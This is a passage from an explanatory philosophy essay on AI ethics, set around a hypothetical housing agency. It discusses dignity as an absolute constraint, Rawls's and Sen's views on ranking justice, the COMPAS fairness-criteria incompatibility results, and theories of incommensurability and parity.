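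The best reply is that only one of these is a violation in the strict sense. Kant says a lying promise is wrong because its victim cannot possibly agree to such treatment or share the aim behind it. Claimants can share the aim of a recording meant to protect them from abuse, at least if the agency explains it and lets them object. They can't share the aim of a caseworker who bullies them, and the five families could not agree to a false accusation that works only because nobody tells them about it. Recording is still a burden, and the agency should keep it small, but it may weigh burdens against other considerations.

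A critic could object, with some justification, that this moves the weighing into the definition of a violation. The Court itself says that judges must decide case by case whether an act treats someone as a mere object, and a judge who dislikes a result can always find that no violation took place. The defence must be that the question concerns the person affected and how others treat them, not how much everyone else would gain. A judge who lets the gains decide is no longer applying the constraint, though this may be difficult to prove.

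### Small risks of a violation

Risk is a harder problem for the absolute view, and Kant gives little help with it. He mentions someone who risks their life to save it, but leaves the question to a later part of ethics.

Suppose the agency's software decides 100,000 claims a year, and each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a false accusation of fraud. The chance of at least one such accusation is about 10% in a year and 63% in ten years. A rule that the agency may never risk violating someone's dignity would forbid every option it has. It could not use the software, employ caseworkers, who also make mistakes, or close the office, which would leave families without a home.

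Giving dignity lexical priority makes matters worse, because any reduction in the risk of a violation, however tiny, would outrank every other use of the agency's money. The agency would have to reduce the risk from one in a million to one in two million before paying for shorter waiting times, even if that reduction took its whole budget.

A risk threshold would not solve this problem, because the result would depend on whether the agency counted its decisions one at a time or all together. If it ignored any risk below one in 100,000, for example, each decision would fall well below the threshold, but the ten-year programme, with its 63% risk, would far exceed it. The agency could make almost any programme acceptable by dividing it into small enough parts.

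A better reply is that dignity forbids choosing to treat someone as a mere object. The manager who plans five false accusations makes that choice, but an agency that makes an honest mistake does not. The same idea seems to underlie the driving rules, which accept risks that technology cannot avoid as long as automated driving does less harm overall than human drivers. The comparison with the alternative is important because a claimant can reasonably accept a one-in-a-million risk from the software if a caseworker would have made the same mistake once in 10,000 cases.

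Good intentions are not enough, however. An agency that knows about its false accusations and does not bother to look for the cause shows contempt for the families, even though it never meant to accuse them. The agency therefore also needs a standard of care. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving suggests one for car makers. When an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the maker is not liable if it did everything that people could reasonably expect. Similarly, even a careful agency would owe a falsely accused family a correction and an apology.

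The word "reasonably" makes cost relevant again. If the agency pays £200,000 for a check that prevents one expected false accusation, and turns down another that would cost £300,000, it has an exchange rate between money and the risk of a violation. An absolutist has to admit this, but the rate applies only to precautions. It would not permit the manager's test, even if the test prevented accusations at £10 each. The absolutist can therefore keep a narrower view, which bans deliberate violations but allows ordinary trade-offs over how hard to work at preventing accidental ones.

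### Is dignity too vague to constrain anything?

An absolute ban on violating dignity assumes that people can recognise a violation. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity "a useless concept" in the *British Medical Journal* in 2003, arguing that it means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy. In a 2008 essay, "The Stupidity of Dignity", the psychologist Steven Pinker complained that writers use the word in contradictory ways. They say that slavery is wrong because it takes away a person's dignity, and also that nothing can take a person's dignity away. If the critics are right, the ban either has no content or prohibits whatever the speaker dislikes.

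Pinker's contradiction has a fairly simple answer, because a person can have the status of dignity without being treated with respect, as happens under slavery. Ulgen relies on this distinction in *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, and so do the German judges when they say that nobody can lose their dignity, although others can violate their right to respect.

Macklin's charge is harder to answer. Ulgen explains both the status and the treatment in terms of autonomy and the capacity to reason, so a critic could remove the word "dignity" from the account and lose very little. One of Ulgen's own examples supports this criticism. During the pandemic, several countries used algorithms to set students' exam grades, which Ulgen says reduced students to "mere statistics". But Norway's data protection authority could object to the International Baccalaureate's grades without appealing to dignity. It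 complained that the algorithm did not process them fairly, accurately or transparently.

The best evidence that dignity adds something comes from wrongs that have little to do with autonomy. Staff who mock a claimant with advanced dementia do them a serious wrong, even if the claimant cannot make any decision about their housing. The German Court holds that people have dignity regardless of their mental state, which a principle of respecting people's choices does not explain. Macklin could answer that "respect for persons" covers the case, and it does, but defenders of dignity had the same thing in mind, so the disagreement is then mostly about which word to use.

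Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, make the idea of dignity more concrete by starting from three kinds of violation described by the philosopher Moshe Halbertal: humiliating people, treating them as exchangeable means, and rejecting what they have to contribute, so that they become superfluous. People affected by a system would then work with its designers to turn dignity into norms, and the norms into requirements that someone can check. At the agency, dignity might lead to the norm that nobody should face an accusation they cannot answer, and then to the requirement that software never sends a fraud notice before a named official has spoken to the claimant. Aizenberg and van den Hoven stress that these steps are not deductions, and that people may dispute each of them. This limits the usefulness of dignity in design, but fairness and privacy have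 the same limit, and few people consider them useless.

Jon Rueda and colleagues proposed in the journal *Patterns* in 2025 that AI ethics should avoid the word "dignity". Green answered in *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics?* that a complicated term should be defined and qualified, not abolished. He adds that dignity serves a political purpose as a foundation for human rights, meant to prevent atrocities, though he concedes that nobody knows how many it has prevented. The advice to define the term is sound, and it matters more for an absolute value than for one weighed against others, because a vague absolute value can be used to veto anything.

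This also limits how much a definition can include. Aizenberg and van den Hoven count large-scale data collection for online advertising as a violation of dignity, because it treats people as exchangeable data points. They also worry that automation could make whole communities of workers superfluous. Both may be serious harms, but if both violate dignity and no violation is ever permissible, a government would have to ban most online advertising and much automation, whatever the benefits. Hardly anyone thinks it should, so people would probably stop treating dignity as absolute without saying so.

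The agency would do better with two separate rules. It could forbid outright a short list of acts, such as knowingly making a false accusation or deceiving claimants to experiment on them. Cold letters, long queues and intrusive questions also show people too little respect, and the agency should try to reduce them, but it may weigh them against speed and cost.

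## Can justice be traded off, against other values or within itself?

Kant said that nothing with a price can make up for the loss of dignity, and some people would say the same of justice. *A Theory of Justice*, by the American philosopher John Rawls (1999), is the best-known defence of this view. Rawls calls justice the first virtue of social institutions, as truth is of theories. He argues that people should give up an elegant theory if it is false, and reform or abolish an efficient law if it is unjust. He lets a society tolerate an injustice only when it has no other way to avoid a greater one. Even this strict view therefore lets people trade one injustice against another, whereas a constraint on violating dignity does not let them trade one violation against another. Rawls also admits that his claims are "expressed too strongly", and sets out to find how much of them he can defend.

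### Rawls's order of principles

Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, talents or aims in life. Behind this "veil of ignorance", nobody has a reason to accept a rule that might leave them worse off for life just to increase everyone's total advantages. Rawls argues that they would instead choose two principles. One gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as the vote, free speech and freedom from arbitrary arrest. The other allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit everyone, especially the worst-off, and if the better positions are open to all.

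The liberties have lexical priority, so a society may not trade any political rights for higher incomes, even if everyone would be richer and the rights would hardly have affected policy.

Rawls wants an order of this kind because he is worried about what he calls intuitionism, the view that there are several basic principles that can conflict and no rule for weighing them. In his example, the two principles are to maximize the total satisfaction in society and to distribute it equally. He plots total satisfaction against equality and draws indifference curves through the points that a person judges equally just. Along each curve, the less equality there is, the more extra satisfaction it takes to make up for a further small loss of equality. Someone who cares mainly about equality will draw different curves from someone who cares mainly about the total, so they may accept the same two principles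 and still disagree about which of two societies is more just.

Rawls calls intuitionism "half a conception" of justice because it doesn't specify how much weight each principle gets, which he considers essential. He doesn't think intuitionism is irrational, and he accepts that it may be true. The intuitionist he describes has an exchange rate between principles, given at each point by the slope of an indifference curve, but has no reason for that rate that could persuade someone with a different one.

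A lexical order removes the need for weights, though it generally rules out a continuous numerical score. It works only if the higher principle requires something definite that a society can achieve, because otherwise the lower principles never apply. Equal liberty may meet this condition, but maximising total satisfaction does not, since a society can nearly always produce more. Rawls concedes that a strict order seems to offend "our sense of moderation", and he offers it only as an approximate solution for certain social circumstances.

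The housing agency cannot apply Rawls's order directly to its software, because Rawls wrote the principles for the basic institutions of a society. He warns against assuming that an office that distributes goods to particular people raises the same questions. But AI designers can borrow the structure. In *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, Ahn (2026) proposes excluding any use of AI that fails a minimum standard of rights, then comparing the remaining uses on several criteria, where a gain on one can make up for a loss on another. Ahn has not tested the proposal, and Rawls's condition applies to it too, since the first step would exclude every system if none could meet all the minimum standards at once.

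### Sen's partial rankings

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, thinks that people can pursue justice without a complete ranking of principles. He distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other option beats. In his example, terrorists threaten one attack that would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and another that would kill a thousand people elsewhere. A man who can prevent only one may reason as carefully as possible and still be unable to rank them or call them equally bad. But he can rank both as less bad than the destruction of all of Iraq. If that were a third possibility, he would have good reason to avoid it and could reasonably accept either of the others.

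Sen, like Chang, holds that people can rank options without a common unit, so he does not think the lack of one causes the gap in this ranking. Some gaps close when people get more information or think longer, while others remain however much people reason.

Sen holds that a partial ranking is often enough to act on. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft both argued for the abolition of slavery. Sen imagines that they would have disagreed about how much room an ideal society should leave for markets, but they did not need to settle that question to agree that ending slavery would make the world more just. Similarly, the housing agency's managers might never agree whether design A or design B is more just, but they could all condemn a system that loses every claim submitted on paper.

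Boot (2011), in *The Aim of a Theory of Justice*, objects that this method works only in the easy cases. People can agree without a theory when one option is better in every respect, or when it comes out ahead however they weigh the respects. Boot gives a case where neither is true. Three people rank need, utility and liberty as grounds of justice:

- One person puts need first, then utility, then liberty.
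- Another puts liberty first, then need, then utility.
- The last puts utility first, then liberty, then need.

Majorities rank need above utility, utility above liberty, and liberty above need. Because these preferences form a cycle, voting can't rank the three principles, and Boot concludes that ranking them requires a theory like Rawls's.

Boot is right that partial rankings don't settle the cases where people most want guidance. But a theory would help these three people only if they could agree on one. Each of them already has a complete ranking, so their problem is disagreement rather than incommensurability. Boot also grants Sen that some pairs of demands of justice may have no order because neither demand is definitely stronger. If so, anyone building a complete theory would have to invent a ranking for them.

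*On Sen on comparative justice* draws a more radical conclusion from Sen's pluralism, arguing that if values are plural in the way he suggests, justice is only one value among many and not a "master idea". If so, Rawls was wrong to call it the first virtue. But one of many values can still take priority, so this conclusion needs a separate argument about how much justice matters compared with the others.

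### The COMPAS dispute

Giving justice priority over efficiency does not resolve conflicts between demands of justice. The best-known example in AI involves COMPAS, Northpointe's software that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their predicted risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to help decide whom to release before trial, so a mistake could deprive a defendant of one of Rawls's basic liberties.

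In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica compared the scores with what defendants did over the next two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as high risk, and generally counted a new arrest as reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these numbers:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
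| Did not reoffend, high score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, high score | 1,369 | 505 |

The false-positive rate, the share of defendants who did not reoffend but had a high score, was 45% for black defendants (805 out of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants. The false-negative rate, the share of reoffenders who had a low score, was 28% for black defendants and 48% for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against black defendants.

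Northpointe answered with a different calculation from the same kind of data. Among defendants with a high score, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. This share, called the positive predictive value (PPV), was nearly the same for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended the software in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluding that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias.

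The two sides were using different criteria of fairness, which Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines precisely:

- **Calibration:** people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend, whichever group they belong to.
- **Predictive parity:** people with a high-risk label are equally likely to reoffend, whichever group they belong to.
- **Error-rate balance:** the false-positive rate is the same in each group, and so is the false-negative rate.

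A risk score can be calibrated and still fail predictive parity. If most people labelled high-risk in one group score 10 and most in the other score 5, the label corresponds to a different average risk in each group, even though each score corresponds to the same risk in both. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at the usual cutoffs, but its error rates differed between groups.

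A judge who sees a high-risk label wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and predictive parity ensures that the answer does not depend on race. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false-positive rate, which is the chance of getting the label anyway. If a high-risk label added twelve months to a sentence, then at ProPublica's rates, among defendants who would not reoffend, black defendants would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants.

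Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing error that had raised the two-year reoffending rate in ProPublica's data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Arrests are also an imperfect record of crime, and no correction of this kind can solve that problem. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, all these measures may be misleading.

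### Why a score cannot meet every criterion

The housing agency would have the same problem with software that flags claims for a manual check, which delays payment. Half of the claims from people with irregular incomes contain a mistake, compared with a fifth of those from people on salaries. In both groups, the software misses 30% of the faulty claims, and 70% of its flags are correct.

Out of 1,000 claims from irregular earners, 500 are faulty. The software flags 350 of these and 150 of the 500 correct claims, so 70% of its flags are on faulty claims and its false-positive rate is 30%. Out of 1,000 claims from people on salaries, 200 are faulty. The software flags 140 of these and 60 of the 800 correct claims, so 70% of its flags are again on faulty claims, but its false-positive rate is only 7.5%.

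An irregular earner who fills in the form correctly is therefore four times as likely to wait for a pointless check, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the software misses the same share of mistakes in each.

The calculation works for any numbers. Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of claims that are faulty, and let FPR and FNR be the false-positive and false-negative rates. The correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of all claims. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of claims that are correct, 1 − p, gives

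FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

With a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3, the false-positive rate is 0.3 × p/(1 − p), which is 30% for a base rate of 50% and 7.5% for a base rate of 20%. If two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, they cannot also have the same rates for both kinds of error, except in extreme cases such as software whose flags are never wrong. In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova used, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable wherever the software satisfied predictive parity.

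In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities, without any cutoff. They require calibration within each group, here meaning that, for example, 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 reoffend. They also require the average score among people who reoffend to be the same in both groups, and likewise among people who don't.

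A few lines of algebra show why these conditions conflict. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of people who do not reoffend, and y the average score of people who do. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p, or (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction. Without perfect prediction, the conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates. The result applies to human judges as well as to software, because the proof does not depend on how the scores are produced.

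Someone therefore has to decide which criterion to relax. If the agency keeps its PPV at 70% and lowers the false-positive rate for irregular earners to 7.5%, the software will miss 82.5% of their faulty claims. Chouldechova calculates that the same kind of change to COMPAS would raise the false-negative rate for black defendants from 28% to about 70%. She thinks that, at least in some cases, it may be better to let the predictive values differ, for instance by using a different cutoff for each group.

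But equal error rates are not always an improvement. The agency could equalise them by randomly cancelling about 11% of the flags on salaried claims and randomly flagging about a quarter of the unflagged salaried claims. Both groups would then have false-positive and false-negative rates of 30%. But 240 correct salaried claims in every 1,000 would face delay, up from 60, and irregular earners would gain nothing. Few people would call this more just, even though it satisfies error-rate balance.

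A better idea is to ask why irregular earners make so many mistakes. If the form is designed for people with a monthly salary, a new form might reduce their error rate to 20%, and the conflict would disappear. The proofs treat base rates as fixed, but an agency can sometimes change them.

### Incompatible criteria and incommensurable values

The proofs show that the criteria are incompatible when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, but not that the values behind them are incommensurable. With the new form, the agency could satisfy every criterion at once, but it would be no closer to having a unit that measures them all, because whether two values share a scale can't depend on the layout of a form.

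The criteria could conflict even if everyone agreed on an exchange rate between errors, because the rate doesn't change the algebra. An official might think that a missed mistake is three times as bad as a pointless delay, and choose the software with the lowest weighted total. Chouldechova cites estimates from criminal justice that a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. The wide range is a reason to doubt that anyone has found the right rate.

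Anyone arguing for incommensurability would first have to show that justice requires more than one of the criteria. If justice required only calibration, the unequal error rates of COMPAS might be regrettable, but they would not show a conflict within justice. Kleinberg and colleagues give a reason to care about each criterion. Without calibration, a judge has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. Without balanced scores, people who will not reoffend get worse scores in one group than in the other, although they have done nothing to deserve it.

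The argument would then have to explain why no unit measures both kinds of failure. Perhaps one concerns what a judge can infer from a score, while the other concerns what society owes to someone who has done nothing wrong. That difference alone isn't enough, because different concerns can still be measured on the same scale.

The claim that two options are incommensurable would need still more support. Someone would have to apply the small-improvement test to two actual designs with respect to justice, and that requires moral judgements about the designs that cannot be derived from theorems about error rates.

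### Should developers keep metrics that conflict?

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, argue that developers should keep conflicting metrics instead of searching for a single correct one. Their moral argument is that groups understand fairness differently, and each metric represents one of these understandings. A developer who drops the false-positive rate therefore ignores the people who understand fairness in terms of false positives.

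They also compare "fair" to Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of the word "game". Some games involve competition and others luck or skill, but no feature is common to all games and only to games. Similarly, any one metric captures only part of what people mean by fairness, so dropping the others loses information.

Their practical argument is that a model trained to meet several conflicting goals cannot rely on shortcuts that serve only one of them. In one example, a privacy requirement made a medical-imaging model 2% worse on data from its own hospital but 5% better on data from other hospitals. This is weak evidence about fairness metrics, because privacy and accuracy can conflict in practice without being mathematically incompatible.

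Dai and Xiao recommend setting a tolerance for each metric to make conflicting metrics usable. They cite a study of 18 real datasets by Andrew Bell and colleagues, which found many models that nearly satisfied all the criteria. The identity shows how this is possible. With base rates of 51% and 39%, and a PPV of 60% and a false-negative rate of 35% in both groups, the false-positive rates differ by 17 percentage points. Allowing the PPVs and the false-negative rates to differ by five points each can reduce that gap to about seven. But Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a model can meet small tolerances on every criterion only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

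Someone still has to choose the tolerances, which involves the same weighing as before. An agency that allows a gap of two points in false-positive rates but ten in predictive value has implicitly decided that pointless delays matter more.

Dai and Xiao consider the objection that the benefit comes from having diverse metrics, not from their inconsistency. They agree that diverse metrics need not conflict in principle, and say they would prefer consistent ones if nothing were lost. They reply that diverse metrics almost always conflict in practice. That is a good reason to tolerate inconsistency, but it makes inconsistency a drawback of keeping several metrics rather than a "feature", as they call it.

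A different objection is that the metrics may not be worth keeping. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* argues that the standard definitions of fairness, privacy and transparency are poor substitutes for the values themselves, and that developers should write more compatible definitions for each setting. The housing agency, for example, might replace the false-positive rate with the number of days that people with correct claims wait. A check that takes an hour does much less harm than one that takes a month, although both count as one false positive. A better definition can reduce a conflict by measuring what matters to people. But if a developer makes the metrics compatible by leaving out a valid complaint, the conflict remains and is harder to see.

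### What price-of-fairness curves show

Developers often compare fairness with accuracy by drawing a curve that shows the best accuracy a model can reach at each level of unfairness they might allow. The loss of accuracy compared with a model under no fairness requirement is called the price of fairness.

How much accuracy is lost depends on the fairness criterion. Statistical parity requires the software to flag the same share of people in each group. Dai and Xiao report a proof by Han Zhao and Geoffrey Gordon that under this criterion the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the difference in their base rates. For the agency, that difference is 30 percentage points. Software that could identify every faulty claim would flag 50% of claims from irregular earners and 20% from people on salaries, so even this software would have to flag some correct claims or miss some faulty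 ones to make the shares equal. If the agency allowed the shares to differ by ten points, the error rates would add up to at least 20 points. If it allowed a difference of 30 points, no errors would be necessary.

Other fairness criteria can reduce accuracy much less. Dai and Xiao cite several studies in which developers equalised error rates between groups with almost no loss of accuracy. The general claim that fairness reduces accuracy is therefore too simple.

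A curve like this is useful because it shows which models make more errors than their level of parity requires. If one model has a ten-point difference in shares and errors that add up to 35 points, and another has the same difference with errors that add up to only 20, the agency can reject the first without deciding how much parity matters. Sen's partial ranking allows this kind of comparison.

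But the curve cannot show which of the best models to choose. In the example, each point of parity adds one point of error. An official who would accept only half a point of error for each point of parity should leave the shares 30 points apart, while one who would accept two should make them equal. Both have read the curve correctly, but they disagree about how much error a point of parity is worth, which is what Rawls's indifference curves describe. The "price" in the name is what the agency would have to give up, and people still have to decide whether parity is worth it.

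The measured loss of accuracy can also be wrong. Accuracy here means agreement with the records. If the agency's past checks found mistakes mainly where its staff expected them, a model that departs from those records may look less accurate than it is. The curve also gives every error equal weight, so a delay that leads to an eviction counts the same as one the claimant hardly notices.

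## Can options that serve different values still be ranked?

Options that serve different values can often be ranked. Suppose a manager at the housing agency proposes design D, which is the same as design B except that it drops every hearing and delivers each decision one minute sooner. D is better on speed, and B is better on the claimant's chance to be heard. The agency may have no unit that measures both, but B is obviously the better way of deciding benefit claims. Chang calls this a nominal-notable comparison, between a very poor example of one kind of value and a very good example of another. Such a ranking can even show roughly how much better one option is. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang points out that achieving a lifetime's goal makes a life go much better than a gourmet meal does.

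Involving several values is therefore not enough to make two options incommensurable, and it may not be necessary either. John Broome's *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997) compares a reddish-purple patch of colour with a reddish-orange one. There may be no answer to which is redder, even though redness is presumably a single quality.

Designs A and B are a harder case. The official in the small-improvement test judged that neither was better, and that A+, which has clearer letters than A, was not better than B. Philosophers disagree about what these judgements show.

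| Account | How A and B compare | What the agency can do |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | One is better or they are equally good, but nobody knows which | Look for evidence, or choose under uncertainty |
| Vagueness | There is no definite answer | Adopt a sharper standard |
| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | Choose either, and perhaps commit to it |
| Incomparability | No positive relation of value holds between them | Choose either, without a comparison to support the choice |
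| Several permissible orderings | Some reasonable weightings favour A and others favour B | Prefer either, as long as its preferences are consistent |

### An unknown ranking

Epistemicists think the official went wrong in the first line of the test by concluding that neither design is better. In their view one is better, but it was impossible to tell which. If B is in fact much better than A, A+ may still not be better than B, even with its clearer letters.

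Chang answers with cases in which it is hard to see what the person could be ignorant of. Someone tries coffee and jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better to them. A slightly more fragrant tea tastes better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. Epistemicists have to say that one of the original drinks did taste better to this person, or that the two tasted equally good, and that the person has no way of finding out. In Chang's other case, a committee compares the published work of two philosophers. Its members read everything, take advice and argue at length, and they conclude that neither philosopher has shown more talent. Chang treats this as positive evidence that neither is better, and asks why careful people would make the same mistake so regularly.

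The agency is more like the committee than the coffee drinker, because no official has special authority over which design is better. Epistemicists also have a reasonable reply about where the rankings change. Suppose engineers improve A in tiny steps, from clearly worse than B to clearly better. Epistemicists need only one hidden point at which A overtakes B. Anyone who thinks there is a middle range, where neither design is better and they are not equal, has to explain why both ends of that range fall where they do.

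Chang finds it hard to believe that one tiny step, such as an extra dollar of salary in a choice between careers, could make the worse option the better one. Epistemicists accept that it could. Many of them also think that a single hair separates the bald from the not bald, though nobody knows which hair. The view is difficult to refute, but it doesn't help the agency much, because a trial can measure errors and delays but not how much a hearing matters, and epistemicists have no special method for finding that out.

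### Vagueness and the collapsing principle

Most people think "bald" has no hidden boundary. Some men are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the matter. Broome thinks "better" is vague in the same way, often because nothing fixes exactly how the relevant factors weigh against each other.

A common analysis of vagueness uses all the acceptable ways of making a word or phrase precise, called its sharpenings. A sentence is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. Some sharpenings of "better way of deciding benefit claims" give more weight to hearings and rank B first, while others give more weight to consistency and rank A first. Every sharpening ranks the designs, so it is definitely true that one is better or they are equally good, but neither is definitely the better one.

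Broome's original argument depends on what he calls the collapsing principle. Under this principle, if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y. To support it, Broome imagines that Canberra, which names its suburbs after great Australians, must choose between two candidates, Exe and Wye, for the next one. It is false that Wye is the greater Australian, but not false that Exe is. The suburb should obviously be named after Exe, and Broome argues that this could not be obvious unless Exe were greater.

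The principle is a problem for anyone who believes in a definite middle stretch with blurred ends. For an improved version of A at the blurred upper end, it is false that B is better than this version, but not false that this version is better than B. The principle then implies that this version is better than B, so it was not in a blurred region. The stretch would therefore need perfectly sharp ends, which is hard to accept for a word like "better".

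But the principle has counterexamples. The philosopher Luke Elson describes a holidaymaker who prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and doesn't otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is indefinite whether France is better than Ireland. The collapsing principle then implies that France is definitely better, so France must definitely be large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large, a contradiction.

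In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022), Broome accepted the counterexample but called the holidaymaker's preference "highly contrived" and suggested that the principle may still hold in ordinary cases. A principle limited to ordinary cases is a much weaker basis for ruling out a definite middle stretch. The vagueness account does not depend on the principle, however, and Elson defends the account without it in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*.

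Chang has a different objection. If Jack has to sort a borderline bald man as "bald" or "not bald", he may as well toss a coin, and if Jill sorts the man differently, they have no real disagreement. But a coin toss would not settle whether keeping a certain promise is morally better than making many people happy, and if Jack and Jill gave different answers, they would have something to argue about. This is a good objection to treating the choice between A and B as a question about words, because two officials who disagree about the importance of hearings are not arguing about how to use "better". Chang grants that there could be a kind of vagueness that leaves borderline cases open to argument, but says that its defenders would have to explain how it works.

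### Parity or incomparability?

The remaining accounts accept the official's judgements as they stand. Joseph Raz concludes that the two options are incomparable. Chang concludes that they may be on a par, which is unrelated to statistical parity between groups. In *Hard Choices*, Chang explains being on a par through differences in value. Lemon sorbet and apple pie differ in tastiness, since one is tart and refreshing and the other sweet and comforting, but the difference does not favour either. The difference would be zero if they were equally tasty, whereas if they were incomparable there would be no difference in tastiness, not even a zero one.

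Chang offers the chaining argument to show that some such pairs are comparable. Her example compares Mozart and Michelangelo, with creativity as the covering consideration. A series of imagined sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, runs from Michelangelo down to a hopeless sculptor called Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang then claims that a small difference in one respect cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. Mozart is therefore comparable with the next sculptor up, and the next, all the way to Michelangelo.

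The same argument works for the agency. B is clearly better than a version of A whose software decides claims at random. If engineers then reduce the error rate a little at a time until they reach A, no single step makes the design incomparable with B, so A and B are comparable.

Chang limits the argument to cases in which the relevant considerations can be balanced against one another. Some economists refuse to compare one person's well-being with another's, and call an outcome better only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. If two people's scores are (10, 9) in one outcome and (9, 10) in another, these economists cannot rank the outcomes. Raising the first person's score in the second outcome by one point gives (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9). This small change in one respect makes an incomparable pair comparable, so the chaining argument would fail if nothing could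 be balanced against a hearing.

Critics attack the claim about small differences. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that its appeal comes from the vagueness of "comparable", just as removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, although removing enough of them does. Chang doubts that "comparable" is vague, because things cannot be more or less comparable, but admits that this may not be decisive. Henrik Andersson suggests in *Parity and Comparability* that the claim may assume what Chang is trying to prove. Boot argues that the claim is false and that Raz was right to infer incomparability. These objections are serious, because someone who believes A and B are incomparable has no reason to accept that the last few steps towards A preserve comparability.

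The dispute matters to Chang because Chang thinks people can choose for reasons only between comparable options. Raz disagrees, saying that if a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear is enough to make choosing it rational. *Hard Choices* replies that if the want is relevant to the choice, it should have counted in the comparison from the start, and if it isn't, bringing it in changes the choice.

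For the agency, the two views differ less than this suggests. On both, it may choose A or B, and it should prefer A+ to A. Chang adds that when options are on a par, people can create a new reason to choose one by committing to it. The agency could commit to hearing every claimant, and would then have a reason to prefer B in later decisions too. Chang has since applied this idea of commitment to the design of AI systems.

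### Several permissible orderings

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, compare options using the preference orderings that a person may reasonably have. One option is better than another if all of these orderings rank it higher. If the orderings rank two options differently, the options are incommensurable. A single scoring function cannot represent this, but a set of them can.

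This allows incommensurability to come in degrees. Hájek and Rabinowicz ask whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, and find no answer. Favouring Einstein gets easier when Chopin and then Schumann replace Bach, and he is clearly the greater genius when compared with the mediocre Salieri of the film *Amadeus*. Hájek and Rabinowicz call an option "almost better" if almost all permissible orderings put it first. This lets the agency distinguish a design that a few reasonable people would reject from one that divides them evenly.

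A chain of such near-improvements can lead back to its starting point. Suppose there are ten designs and ten permissible orderings. The first ordering ranks the designs from 1 down to 10, and each later ordering moves the previous one's top design to the bottom. Each design then ranks above the next in nine of the ten orderings, and design 10 ranks above design 1 in nine.

The degree is also hard to measure when there are too many weightings to count. Suppose hearings may reasonably receive between 40% and 70% of the weight, with the rest going to consistency, and A wins whenever hearings receive less than half. A third of that range favours A. But the agency could describe the same weightings by the ratio of the hearings weight to the consistency weight, which runs from about 0.67 to 2.33. A wins when the ratio is below 1, which covers only a fifth of that range. Somebody has to choose which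 description to use, so the agency should not treat the degree as exact.

Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call the proposal a step forward but argue that it can solve the population ethics puzzle it was designed for only with serious drawbacks. Their criticism does not affect the simpler idea that reasonable people can rank A and B differently.

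### Is refusing to compare part of valuing something?

Raz also has an argument that depends less on how options happen to compare. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz explains this indignation by saying that judging companionship and money to be incommensurable is part of having a companion. People willing to trade one for the other may live well in other ways, but they are incapable of companionship. Philosophers call this constitutive incommensurability.

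Elizabeth Anderson argues that a comparison of overall value is neither true nor false if it serves no practical purpose. Ranking every work of art would be pointless, for instance, and it makes sense to decide on a whim how to spend a free Sunday. Anderson's most serious case is a person who can save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship. In ordinary moral thinking, the person would ask what they owe their mother and their friend, without comparing how much each is worth.

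Chang replies to Raz that incommensurability would then depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. Chang replies to Anderson that people sometimes need the comparisons that seem pointless, as a museum would if it had to choose which paintings to rescue from a fire. Choices that people can leave to whim are fairly rare. Two goods can also be comparable without sharing a valuable property, so the difference between what we owe a mother and what we owe a friend does not rule out a comparison.

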